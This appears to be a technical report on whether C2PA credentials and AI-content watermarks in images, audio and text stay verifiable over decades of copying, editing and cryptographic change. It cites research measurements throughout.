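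Signatures could fail more suddenly. A large enough quantum computer could work out a private key from the public key in a certificate for both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the only kinds that version 2.3 allows. Quantum computers are a much smaller threat to SHA-256. A forger could sign as any camera from 2026, and could also forge the time-stamp if the authority had used the same kinds of algorithm. The photographer's file would still pass every test, but fakes would pass too, so historians could no longer use the tests to distinguish them.

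Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break a 2048-bit RSA key have fallen. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million imperfect qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million.

In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed to deprecate RSA keys of that size after 2030 and to disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. The dates apply to US government systems, but other organisations tend to follow NIST. For a file from September 2026, 2035 is year 9, before the time-stamping authority's certificate expires in this example. Year 30 is therefore much too late a date to assume for an algorithm failure.

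#### What C2PA does with an old algorithm

The C2PA specification keeps an allowed list and a deprecated list of signature algorithms. Software may use algorithms on the allowed list to make new signatures, but may use those on the deprecated list only to check old ones. The deprecated list was empty in version 2.3. C2PA can forbid an algorithm by removing it from both lists, and verifiers must then reject every claim that uses it.

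That rule makes no exception for signatures that provably came before the algorithm was broken. If C2PA forbids the algorithm that the photographer's editing program used to sign her file, the file fails, however good its time-stamp is. If C2PA only deprecates the algorithm, the file can still pass, and a forger would have to produce an acceptable time-stamp from before the certificate expired. Deprecation is the better choice for old pictures as long as time-stamps remain secure, but it becomes dangerous once someone can forge them too.

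#### Signatures that resist quantum computers

NIST published a replacement signature scheme, ML-DSA, in 2024. Adding it to C2PA depends partly on other standards, because C2PA builds its signatures and time-stamps on existing formats. *Use of the ML-DSA Signature Algorithm in the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS)* (Salter, Raine and Van Geest, 2025) specifies how to use ML-DSA in CMS, the format on which RFC 3161 time-stamp tokens are based. The draft standard *Composite ML-DSA CMS* (Ounsworth, Gray and colleagues, 2026) combines ML-DSA with RSA or an elliptic-curve signature, so that a forger would have to break both.

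Signature size should not be much of an obstacle. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the elliptic-curve signature that C2PA recommends. Even with the larger certificates, this adds little to a four-megabyte photograph.

Version 2.3 does not yet allow ML-DSA. This also affects time-stamps, because a verifier must ignore any time-stamp token whose signature algorithm is not on C2PA's lists. If an archive bought a quantum-resistant time-stamp for the photographer's picture, a verifier that follows version 2.3 would ignore the time-stamp.

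### Renewing the proof before it fails

A well-established way to keep a signature verifiable after its algorithms fail is to add a new time-stamp, made with stronger algorithms, while the old ones are still safe.

Suppose the original timestamp token dates from 2026 and uses an elliptic-curve signature. In 2033 an archive gets a second token, with a quantum-resistant signature, that covers both the picture and the first token. In 2050 someone breaks elliptic-curve signatures. A reader in 2056 can still verify the second token, which proves that the first one existed in 2033. Nobody could forge elliptic-curve signatures then, so the first token must be genuine, and it proves that the photographer's signature existed in 2026.

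In general, if the tokens date from times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and their algorithms break at times b₁, b₂, …, bₙ, the proof holds at a later time T if

tᵢ₊₁ < bᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, and T < bₙ.

Missing one renewal leaves a gap in the chain of time-stamps that a later time-stamp can't repair. No one knows in advance when the cryptography will be broken, and an attacker who breaks it may keep that secret, so a careful archive would renew years before it seems necessary.

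Two existing standards work this way:

- Evidence records, which the internet standard RFC 4998 defined in 2007, are for large collections. The archive hashes every file, then hashes the results together in pairs until a single hash is left, and gets one time-stamp for that. Each file needs only the hashes along its own branch to prove that it was included. If the time-stamp's signature is weakening, the archive can stamp the old time-stamp again without opening any files. If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to read and hash every file again.
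- Long-term PDF signatures, part of a European standard called PAdES, keep the evidence inside the document. Each round adds the certificates and revocation records needed to check the previous round, then a new time-stamp over the whole file.

C2PA has tried something similar. In September 2024, version 2.1 introduced the time-stamp manifest, a separate manifest used only to prove that a file existed at a certain time. C2PA's implementation guidance compares it to the document time-stamps in European signature standards. Version 2.2 replaced it eight months later with time-stamp assertions. Under version 2.3, verifiers are not supposed to read time-stamp manifests, though the guidance for the same version still recommends adding them. As a result, new software may ignore the time-stamp manifests that people added in early 2025, on C2PA's advice, to preserve their files' credentials.

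The replacement is meant for signatures that never had a time-stamp. A verifier checks an added token only if the original is missing or fails, and the added token's date must fall within the signing certificate's validity period. The archive's token from 2033 would fail that test because the certificate expired in 2027. Version 2.3's rules for checking time-stamps also have no step for using a later token to validate an earlier one, so the replacement doesn't provide a renewal chain.

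An archive can also build the chain by adding its own manifests. In 2033 it could verify the photographer's file, then sign and time-stamp a new manifest containing the result of the check, a hash of the old manifest and a hash of the picture made with whatever function is then considered strong. It would do the same again in the 2040s. A reader in 2056 would then rely mainly on the archive's statement that the original passed in 2033. An expert could trace the hashes back to 2026, but ordinary checking software might just report that the oldest manifest had failed. For now, archives that want machine-checkable renewal would do better to keep evidence records alongside the files.

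### Who would renew billions of files?

The time-stamps would cost very little, because one token can cover a billion pictures in an evidence record. Each picture needs about 30 hashes to prove its place, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion, and at 32 bytes each these take up 960 bytes. Renewing only the time-stamp means stamping one token again, whatever the size of the collection. Archives will probably need this kind of renewal first, because quantum computers threaten signatures much more than hashes.

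Replacing the hash function takes more work but is still manageable. A billion four-megabyte photographs come to four petabytes. A system that reads one gigabyte per second would finish in about 46 days, and a large institution could run several at once.

Renewing the signatures is difficult because the files are scattered. C2PA reports that platforms now let millions of users attach credentials to their pictures and videos. Most of these files will sit on phones, old drives and cloud accounts, and their owners are unlikely to know that the signatures need renewing. Camera makers and AI companies sign files as they leave the device or server, but C2PA does not require them to find those files again ten years later. Software could renew credentials automatically, as it now installs security updates. A cloud photo service would be well placed to offer this, but it would have to preserve the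 original bytes and keep renewing the credentials for decades.

Renewal is therefore realistic for collections that institutions maintain, but unlikely for most scattered copies. The photographer could improve her file's chances by getting it a trusted time-stamp before the certificate expires in 2027, and by giving an untouched copy to an archive that will renew it before 2035. If she leaves the file on her drive at home, a reader in 2056 may be unable to tell her signature from a forgery, even if every byte is intact.

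## Watermarks in images, audio and video under repeated copying

If the historian's copy of the ChatGPT picture has lost its credential, the SynthID watermark may still be readable. But each new copy can damage the watermark, and some kinds of copying damage it far more than others.

### How a learned watermark works

Early watermarks followed hand-written rules, for example by slightly raising or lowering chosen frequencies in a picture. Most recent ones come from two neural networks trained together:

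1. An encoder receives a picture and a payload, such as 100 random bits. It computes a faint pattern, called the residual, and adds it to the picture.
2. Other software damages the marked picture at random by compressing, cropping, blurring or brightening it.
3. A decoder receives only the damaged picture and guesses each bit.
4. The training program adjusts both networks so that the decoder makes fewer mistakes, and penalises the encoder for changes that people could see.

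Over many rounds of training, the encoder learns patterns that survive the simulated damage. This process does not prepare the watermark for damage that the training left out, which is a problem for files that will pass through software nobody has written yet.

Google DeepMind built SynthID for images in this way, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain. If x is the original picture and f(x) the marked one, training looks for the encoder and decoder that make the fewest errors after random damage, on the condition that

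d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

where d measures the visible difference and ε is the largest difference allowed. SynthID adds its watermark after the image generator has finished, so one system can mark the output of many models. By October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

Two open methods work similarly. PixelSeal embeds 256 bits in an image or video, and for video its decoder averages the readings from all the frames. Meta's AudioSeal embeds 16 bits in audio. Its detector checks each moment of a recording separately, so it can locate a marked passage in an otherwise unmarked recording.

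### Invisibility, payload and robustness

The designer has to balance robustness, invisibility and payload length. A stronger residual survives more damage but is easier to see, and a longer payload leaves fewer pixels for each bit.

According to *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026), the easiest place to hide a pattern in an image is in faint, fine detail, which lossy compression discards. Audio has the same problem. *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) points out that audio watermarks and audio codecs (the programs that compress and decompress sound) often rely on similar models of what people cannot hear.

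Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured the trade-off between faintness and robustness in openly available watermarks. They marked 85 images, 46 audio clips and six short videos, put them through routine changes and compared the decoded bits with the originals. PixelSeal, whose strength is adjustable, lost 0.2% of its bits at its default strength of 0.2 when they compressed the images as JPEGs at quality 75, a common setting. At half that strength, the watermark was fainter but lost 9.3% of its bits.

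Two related watermarks, Video Seal and ChunkySeal, show the effect of payload size. After the same JPEG compression, Video Seal lost 0.3% of its 256 bits and ChunkySeal lost 6.6% of its 1,024. On the smallest pictures in the test, at 768 by 512 pixels, ChunkySeal lost 21%. Most of the learned watermarks did worst on these small pictures, which is a problem for anyone who saves the reduced versions that social networks deliver.

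A stronger watermark does not always survive compression better. When Kazempourradi and colleagues raised Video Seal's watermark strength from 0.4 to 1.1, the videos looked much worse, and the share of bits decoded wrongly after ordinary video compression rose from almost zero to 4.6%. The codec damaged the stronger watermark, and the decoder had not been trained on watermarks that strong.

Some images have almost no room for a hidden watermark. Gowal and colleagues list logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and slow colour gradients among the difficult cases, and mention the option of leaving nearly uniform images unmarked. A plain AI-generated logo might therefore have no watermark even if its maker marks everything else.

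### How many bits must match

A decoder produces bits from any picture, marked or not. On an unmarked picture each bit is roughly a coin toss, so about half of them will match any given payload by luck. A verifier therefore has to decide how many matches are enough. If the payload has n bits and the verifier requires at least k matches, the chance that an unmarked picture passes is

P = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = k to n,

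where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. For 100 bits, k = 74 gives about 0.83 in a million. Requiring only 73 would raise it to about 2.3 in a million. A verifier that wants fewer than one false match in a million must therefore insist on 74, which leaves room for 26 damaged bits.

Longer payloads can tolerate a higher share of errors. PixelSeal needs 167 matches out of 256 for the same protection, so almost 35% of its bits can be wrong. AudioSeal's 16 bits are too few for this test, because even a perfect match occurs by chance once in 65,536 tries.

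The calculation assumes that the verifier already knows which payload to expect, but the historian does not. If she compares her 100 bits with a million registered payloads, she should expect about 0.8 false matches from a single unmarked picture. To bring the risk for the whole search back below one in a million, she would have to require at least 85 of the bits to match, which would allow only 15 errors.

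Even a few wrong bits prevent an exact reading of the payload. After JPEG compression, PixelSeal at strength 0.15 kept 98.8% of its bits, and every picture passed the 167-bit test. But all 256 bits were correct in only 32% of the pictures. Adobe's TrustMark reduces this problem by reserving 35 of its 100 bits for error correction. At its default strength, its most robust version recovered the full payload from every picture.

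Error correction can produce false matches when the detector doesn't know which payload to expect. TrustMark's detector reports a watermark whenever it can correct the bits into a valid message, and random bits are sometimes close enough to one by chance. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested each of TrustMark's four versions on the 85 unwatermarked images, each in four forms (untouched, compressed, shrunk and cropped). Depending on the version, the detector reported a watermark in 2.1% to 4.4% of single checks, and in at least one of the four forms for 5.9% to 15.3% of the images. If the historian ran this detector once on 10,000 real photographs, it would report watermarks in a few hundred of them. The same bits produced no false matches when the researchers tested them against an expected payload with the 74-bit rule.

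That rule also depends on the coin-toss assumption. Gowal and colleagues warn that decoded bits usually don't behave like fair coins, so they compare each picture's score with the scores of known unmarked pictures. With n unmarked pictures, the smallest error probability this method can support is 1/(n + 1), so a claim of one in a million takes about a million pictures. Kazempourradi's team found that PixelSeal's bits did follow the coin-toss pattern closely. But they tested only 85 pictures, so the absence of false matches shows little more than that the true rate is probably below 4.2%, and the one-in-a-million figure still comes from the formula.

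### What survives a single copy

Everyday compression does little damage to the better watermarks. In the Kazempourradi benchmark, AudioSeal kept 99.7% of its bits after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second. PixelSeal kept 99.9% after H.264 video compression, although the researchers had to double its default strength before it passed on all six clips. The image watermarks that did well under JPEG compression also survived resizing, blurring and changes in brightness.

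When the researchers cropped each image to the middle half of its width and height, leaving a quarter of the picture, TrustMark and Video Seal fell to about 50% correct bits, which is no better than guessing. PixelSeal kept 83% of its bits correct, still enough to pass its 167-bit test. Watermark Anything, which looks for the watermark pixel by pixel, kept 96%.

An audio watermark can also fail because of the frequencies it uses. The researchers converted recordings from both versions of AudioSeal to a low sampling rate and back, which removes every frequency above 4 kHz, much as an old telephone line does. The basic version puts most of its watermark signal below 2 kHz, and 99.9% of its bits survived. The version for live streaming puts most of its signal between 4 and 6 kHz, and its bits could be recovered no more accurately than by chance.

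SynthID has the best published results for images. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of change, including rotations, filters and text overlays. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of the marked pictures when the strength of each change was random, and 99.7% when every change was at its most severe. The next-best method detected 91% and 83%. Google was testing its own product and chose the changes, so some of the advantage may come from training on the same kinds of change. But the gap is wide enough that SynthID is probably more durable than the open alternatives.

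#### The same file on a different processor

A watermark can also decode differently on different computers, even when nobody has copied or altered the file. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded the same twelve videos and one picture on two computers, one with an x86 processor (the type in most servers) and one with an ARM processor (the type in phones and recent Macs). For two of the videos, the decoded payloads differed by up to 2 bits out of 256.

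The two computers' readings differed because of colour conversion, not the neural network. Video files store brightness and colour separately, and software has to convert them to red, green and blue before the decoder can use them. Both computers ran the same version of the conversion library but produced slightly different colours. When the researchers gave both computers the same converted frames, the readings agreed almost perfectly.

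Two wrong bits don't affect a test that tolerates 89, but they matter if someone needs to read an exact reference number and the watermark has no error correction. A computer in 2056 may differ from today's by much more than these two computers differ from each other, so anyone preserving a detector should also preserve its colour conversion.

### Eighteen copies in theory

Suppose that every copy flips 2% of the bits at random, independently of earlier copies. This is somewhat worse than the 1.2% that PixelSeal lost at strength 0.15 in one JPEG compression. A bit that flips twice is correct again, so a bit is wrong after m copies only if it has flipped an odd number of times. The probability of that is

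(1 − 0.96ᵐ) / 2.

The 0.96 is 1 minus twice the flip rate. The formula gives a bit error rate of 2% after one copy and 3.92% after two. After many copies the rate approaches 50%, at which point the payload is lost. It reaches 26%, the most a 100-bit payload can tolerate, after about 18 copies.

| Copies | Bits wrong on average | Chance that at least 74 of 100 bits match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Almost 100% |
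| 5 | 9% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 17% | Over 99% |
| 18 | 26% | About half |
| 25 | 32% | About 12% |
| 40 | 40% | Under 1% |

The watermark seems intact for ten copies but is almost always unreadable by the fortieth. A historian who has to search a million payloads, and so needs 85 matches, can no longer identify the watermark after about nine copies. PixelSeal's longer payload would last for about 29 copies at the same flip rate.

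### Why real copies behave differently

In practice, the damage from each copy depends on the copies before it. JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 10, an amount of 47 becomes 50. Saving the picture again with the same step leaves it at 50, so the second copy does almost no new damage. Saving it with a step of 7 instead would change the 50 to 49, and another save with a different step could change it again.

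*Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points* (2025) confirms that a picture stops changing after a few rounds of compression at the same setting. Watermarks benefit from this. In *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026), watermark recovery after two compressions at quality 75 was close to recovery after one. Sending an image through the same app eighteen times might therefore damage its watermark little more than sending it once.

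Combined changes do much more damage. In the hardest part of Google's test, which applied several changes together, each at its most severe, SynthID-O still detected the watermark in 98% of the pictures, while the seven other models detected it in between 4% and 56%. A single tight crop can also do as much damage as the formula predicts for dozens of copies. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to a watermark's condition, because the most damaging step usually matters more.

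*Watermarking Digital Images Based on a Content Based Image Retrieval Technique* (2008) reports a small test in which watermarked pictures were printed on plain paper and scanned back in. The detector found the watermark in five of six combinations of compression and print quality, missing it only when the heaviest compression was combined with ordinary printing. Later watermarks, including StegaStamp, were trained specifically for printing and rephotographing, but human raters in Gowal and colleagues' study noticed more flaws in StegaStamp's pictures than in those of any other method.

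### Codecs that rebuild the sound or picture

MP3 and JPEG date from the 1990s, so today's designers can train watermarking systems against them. Neural codecs are newer and work differently. A neural audio codec represents each fraction of a second with a few entries from a learned codebook, and a second network generates similar sound from those entries. A watermark that the codebook cannot represent is lost, even if the speech sounds the same.

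*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested 1,000 speech recordings, including some that had passed through two or three randomly chosen neural codecs in a row. It is one of the few direct measurements of chained copying. The study also trained new watermarks against neural codecs. The last column of the table shows the one with the broadest robustness, which was trained on two codecs, Mimi and SNAC.

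| Speech after | AudioSeal detected | WavMark detected | Trained on Mimi and SNAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, 32 kbit/s | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| DAC (neural), 8 kbit/s | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| EnCodec (neural), 6 kbit/s | 63% | 0.5% | 98% |
| SpeechTokenizer (neural), 4 kbit/s | 2.2% | 2.2% | 63% |
| Mimi (neural), 1.1 kbit/s | 1.3% | 0.2% | 84% |
| SNAC (neural), 1 kbit/s | 1.0% | 1.1% | 80% |
| Two random neural codecs | 7.2% | 1.1% | 51% |
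| Three random neural codecs | 1.8% | 0.1% | 22% |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, a detection rate of 1% or 2% means the watermark is practically gone. AudioSeal survives MP3 compression intact, but a single pass through the neural codecs Mimi or SNAC removes it. Much of the loss in the chains probably occurs because they happened to include one of these codecs. The specially trained watermark shows that designers can do better, but in most cases it still did not survive three neural codecs, and it was somewhat less robust to MP3.

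Other studies found the same general pattern, but some of their numbers differ. *NeuMark* (2026) also found that AudioSeal and WavMark hold up well under ordinary processing but degrade severely under neural codecs. Juvela found that both survived DAC almost perfectly, but in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), AudioSeal's detection rate after DAC ranged from 55% to 91% depending on the codec's quality setting, and WavMark's was zero. The studies used different codec settings and detection rules, so a claim that a watermark survives a particular codec means little without those details.

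Neural codecs are already widely used for compression and speech generation, according to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026). A voice-messaging service or sound archive that switches to one to save space may, without meaning to, erase the watermarks in everything it converts.

Neural compression may also weaken watermarks in images. JPEG AI is the first complete image-compression standard based on neural networks, according to *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (2024). *ONRW* (2026) tested image watermarks against seven neural compression models, and several of the watermarks, including the paper's own, lost much of their accuracy as compression increased. This suggests that JPEG AI could damage today's watermarks more than ordinary JPEG does, at least at small file sizes. Jia and colleagues similarly conclude that watermarks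 and credentials in general often fail when a file takes a route their designers did not plan for.

Gowal and colleagues explain that developers can't revise the watermark in a picture already in circulation, but they can keep improving the decoder. In 2040, Google could in principle train a new decoder to read 2026 watermarks in pictures that have passed through the codecs of the 2030s. That would help with watermarks that a codec has distorted, but no decoder can recover a pattern that the codec has removed completely. The historian would also need access to the new decoder, and Google would have to keep supporting every old version of the watermark.

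### Editing that redraws the picture

Many AI image editors use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. To change a picture, these editors add noise to it, then remove the noise step by step while following the user's instruction. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Editing Away the Evidence* that this process can destroy a watermark even when the user only wants to brighten the picture or remove a blemish.

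Their reasoning starts from the standard formula for adding noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise,

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the edit gets stronger. Suppose that pixel values run from −1 to 1, the watermark changes them by about 0.01, and the edit uses a = 0.5. The watermark shrinks to about 0.007, while the noise has a typical size of about 0.7, a hundred times larger. The model then rebuilds the picture from what it has learned about realistic images. It has no reason to restore a faint pattern that ordinary pictures lack, so the new version may look right and contain no readable watermark.

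The result tables in Qi and colleagues' paper are hypothetical, so the paper offers an argument but no measurements. The argument fits the findings on neural codecs, which also rebuild content from a learned model. It should apply equally to AI tools that enlarge or restore pictures by regenerating their detail. A family that restores its old holiday pictures in 2040, or an archive that sharpens a small thumbnail, could remove a watermark without knowing it was there. For audio, Juvela lists neural noise removal among the processes to which recent watermarks are vulnerable.

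Repeated regeneration weakens a watermark further. *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which each round multiplies the watermark's contribution by a constant b less than 1, so bᴸ of it remains after L rounds. If b were 0.8, ten rounds would leave about 11%. For a payload of any fixed size, enough rounds will make the watermark too weak for a decoder to read reliably.

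*Hidden in the Noise* (2024) reports an encouraging exception, a watermark placed in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts a picture. Regenerating marked pictures up to 50 times weakened the link to the original noise with each round, but the detection rate remained very high. Two unrelated noise patterns have almost nothing in common, so even a slight resemblance is strong evidence of the watermark. This doesn't contradict the mathematical result, because recognising one of a limited set of known patterns takes far less information than reading a long payload.

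Rules that require AI tools to mark their output can add to the damage, because a second tool used to edit a marked picture may add its own watermark. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of image watermarks, found that applying most methods a second time effectively removes the first watermark. Methods that use a secret key could survive if the second watermark used a different key, and watermarks from different methods can often coexist in the same picture. *FiLM-CAM* (2026) marked a picture many times, with a new key and payload each time, and both the picture quality and the readability of the payload fell steeply. A picture edited with several legally compliant AI tools could therefore end up with a record of only the last one.

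### Whether any watermark can resist deliberate removal

People also remove watermarks on purpose, and there is a theoretical reason to think that no design can stop them. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without a significant loss of quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

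- The attacker can judge whether a changed output is as good as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, added together, can lead to any of a wide range of equally good outputs.

The attacker doesn't need the secret key or any knowledge of the watermarking method. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack's two assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improve.

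*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions on watermarked text and found that neither held well. After hundreds of changes, AI models could still match every altered text to its original, so the texts had not moved far from where they started. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on F1, a standard accuracy measure. Removal succeeded 26% of the time on average, but only about 10% of the time when people had to confirm that the quality was intact. These results cover only text and come from models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best. Better models should make both assumptions more realistic, as Zhang's team predicted, so the 10% figure is likely to be out of date.

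The theorem matters less to the historian than its title suggests, because it allows the attacker to end up with different content of equally high quality. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a student who wants to hide the use of AI needs only another essay that would get the same grade. Someone who saves the flood picture wants that particular picture, and the app that recompresses it isn't searching for an unmarked version. Most copying is probably like this, with no one trying to remove the watermark.

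For accidental damage, the more relevant idea is what Zhang and colleagues call a weak watermark, which only has to survive a specified set of changes. They accept that such watermarks can help trace a particular image or text and keep AI output out of training data. Their proof does not rule out a watermark that survives thirty years of ordinary copying, but nobody can specify in 2026 which changes will be ordinary in 2046.

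Imperfect watermarks can also answer questions about large collections. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) proposes using them to measure how much synthetic content a platform contains, with a music service and a preprint server as examples. Errors on single files matter less there, provided that their rates are known. If a detector finds a share s of files marked, recovers a share d of real watermarks and raises false alarms on a share f of unmarked files, the true share of files that started out with a watermark is

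(s − f) / (d − f).

Suppose the historian scans a million pictures from the closed network and the detector flags 12% of them. If it detects 60% of real watermarks and has a 2% false-alarm rate, about 17% of the pictures were originally marked. If thirty years of copying have reduced the detection rate to 40%, the estimate rises to about 26%. To find out which estimate is right, she would need pictures known to have had a watermark in 2026 that have since been through the same copying as the rest.

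## Watermarks in text under editing, translation and excerpting

The historian's folder also contains writing, including a long eyewitness account of the flood that someone may have generated with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Text survives copying better than pictures do because platforms don't remove letters to save space. The words stay the same when someone pastes the account into an email, converts it to another format or prints it.

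Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, is only a sequence of characters, with no room for the metadata that a PDF or Word file can hold. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) found no practical way to attach metadata to such answers. Even if a document has a signed credential, copying a paragraph out of it does not copy the credential.

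AI companies put the watermark in the choice of words. Copying the words also copies the watermark, which fades only as people replace those words or mix them with others. People may do a lot of both over several decades as they quote, shorten, rewrite and translate the text.

### How a key can choose a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the sentence "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and readers would rarely care which.

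A watermark uses a secret key and the last few words to influence which word a language model picks next. A detector with the same key can test whether the word choices in the finished text fit the key. It needs the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) but not necessarily the model, so it could still work in 2056 even if the models of 2026 no longer run.

#### Green lists

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published one of the first such schemes in 2023. It works like this:

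1. Before each word, software computes a hash from the key and the preceding word or words.
2. The hash determines a random division of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, often of equal size.
3. The software raises the probabilities of the green words, and the model's next word is drawn as usual. A red word can still win if it is clearly the right one.
4. Later, the detector recreates the lists and counts the green words.

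About half the words in an unmarked text will be green by chance. If g of the T words are green, the detector computes

z = (g − T/2) / (½√T),

which measures how far the count lies above chance, in standard deviations. In Puccetti's example, a marked passage has 72 green tokens out of 100, so z is 4.4. An unmarked passage has 51 out of 91, and z is only 1.15. Researchers often set the threshold at 4, which an unmarked passage would exceed about once in 30,000 tries.

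#### Aaronson's random numbers

The green list makes some words more common than the model would have made them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme in 2022 that avoids this. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe it as the basis for their own watermark at Meta. The key and the preceding words give every candidate word a number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the highest value of

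R^(1/p),

where p is the model's probability for that word. Suppose that "overcast", "grey" and "damp" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that their numbers are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The results are 0.36, 0.57 and 0.35, so "grey" wins. After other preceding words the numbers would be different. Averaged over all possible keys, each word wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require.

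The detector recalculates R for every word in the text and adds up the values of −ln(1 − R). An unmarked word contributes 1 on average. A marked word contributes 1.5 on average if it was one of two equally likely choices, but barely more than 1 if it was almost certain. Predictable text therefore carries little signal under this scheme and the others.

The drawback is that the same prompt always produces the same answer. TextSeal gets around this by switching at random between two keys.

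#### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word through a knockout tournament. In Puccetti's simplified version, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, and a likely word can appear several times. It then uses three green lists in turn to cut the eight candidates to four, then two, then one. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers. The detector checks the text against all the lists, so each word provides several pieces of evidence.

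### What quoting and editing do to the signal

The green list is the easiest scheme to calculate with. Suppose that 70% of the words in a marked text are green. The formula for z then simplifies to

z = 0.4 × √T,

or 5.7 for 200 words. If someone replaces half of those words, about half of the replacements will be green by luck. The green share falls to 60% and z to 2.8. Because z grows only with the square root of the length, it takes 800 words edited in the same way to get back to 5.7.

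| What the historian has | Share of green words | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 marked words, unedited | 70% | 5.7 |
| A 50-word quotation from them | 70% | 2.8 |
| 200 words, half of them replaced | 60% | 2.8 |
| 800 words, half of them replaced | 60% | 5.7 |
| 200 marked words in a 2,000-word article | 52% | 1.8 |

The replacement rows are optimistic for most green-list schemes, because the list for each word depends on the word before it. When an editor changes a word, the detector also uses the wrong list for the next one. If the list depends on k preceding words and an editor replaces a share r of the words at random, the share of original scores that survive is

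(1 − r)^(k + 1).

If the watermark uses one preceding word and half the words are replaced, only a quarter of the scores survive, and z for the 200-word text is 1.4 instead of 2.8. Kirchenbauer's team recommended using four preceding words, according to Puccetti. In that case, replacing 10% of the words spoils 41% of the scores. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) criticizes long windows for the same reason, since an attacker needs to replace only one word in each. Designers accept this weakness because short windows make it easier for outsiders to work out the lists and forge the watermark.

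The kind of editing therefore matters as much as the amount. A newspaper that cuts the last 100 words of the account leaves the first 100 with a z-score of 4. A copy editor who replaces every other word also changes 100 words, but removes nearly all of the signal.

#### Short quotations and long documents

Puccetti notes that text watermarks perform much worse on passages shorter than about 30 to 50 words. Schneier (2024) writes in *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text* that SynthID-Text detection works at 200 tokens, which is also the threshold in the EU's Code of Practice. Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal on answers in five languages that averaged about 150 tokens, and detected 63% of them with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

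The historian can sometimes make up for short excerpts by combining them. Forty different quotations of 30 words each come to 1,200 words, which would give a z of almost 14 if they all came from text marked with the same key. She would have to discard duplicates first, because a press release that a hundred newspapers reprinted is no stronger evidence than a single copy. Sander's detector counts each combination of a word and its context only once, because repeated copies always give the same score.

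A watermarked passage can also be hard to detect inside a long document. Sander's team inserted 400 marked tokens into ordinary Wikipedia text. Once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, testing it as a whole no longer detected the watermark, even at a lenient 1% false-alarm rate. Testing overlapping windows of the text, with a correction for the number of windows tried, still detected it at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3% of the text was marked. In an 8,000-token document, this search also worked when the marked text was split into three pieces, but it worked poorly with five pieces of about 80 tokens each. Meta was testing its own method, but most of the advantage comes from the window search, which others could adopt.

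Because a watermark can survive editing, someone can delete the word "not" from a marked sentence and reverse its meaning while z hardly changes. Puccetti warns that people could use such edits to attribute harmful statements to an AI company. A historian therefore can't use a watermark to confirm a text's wording, but could use a signed credential.

### How much survives a paraphrase

The benchmark *Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, updated 2025) compared a dozen text watermarks under the same conditions. In the main test, an open model wrote conclusions for academic papers, and the researchers set each detector to raise false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts. They then altered the marked texts, sometimes with Dipper, an AI model built for paraphrasing. In the table, "Fixed list" refers to Unigram, a variant of the green list that uses the same list for every word.

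| Change to the text | Green list | Fixed list | Aaronson | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Synonyms | 89% | 98% | 99% | 92% |
| Typing errors | 22% | 93% | 96% | 32% |
| Lighter paraphrase | 67% | 98% | 64% | 65% |
| Heavier paraphrase | 49% | 88% | 56% | 50% |
| Translation to French and back | 22% | 92% | 67% | 23% |
| One marked passage, a quarter of the text | 83% | 71% | 95% | 83% |
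| One marked passage, a tenth of the text | 0% | 86% | 86% | 4% |

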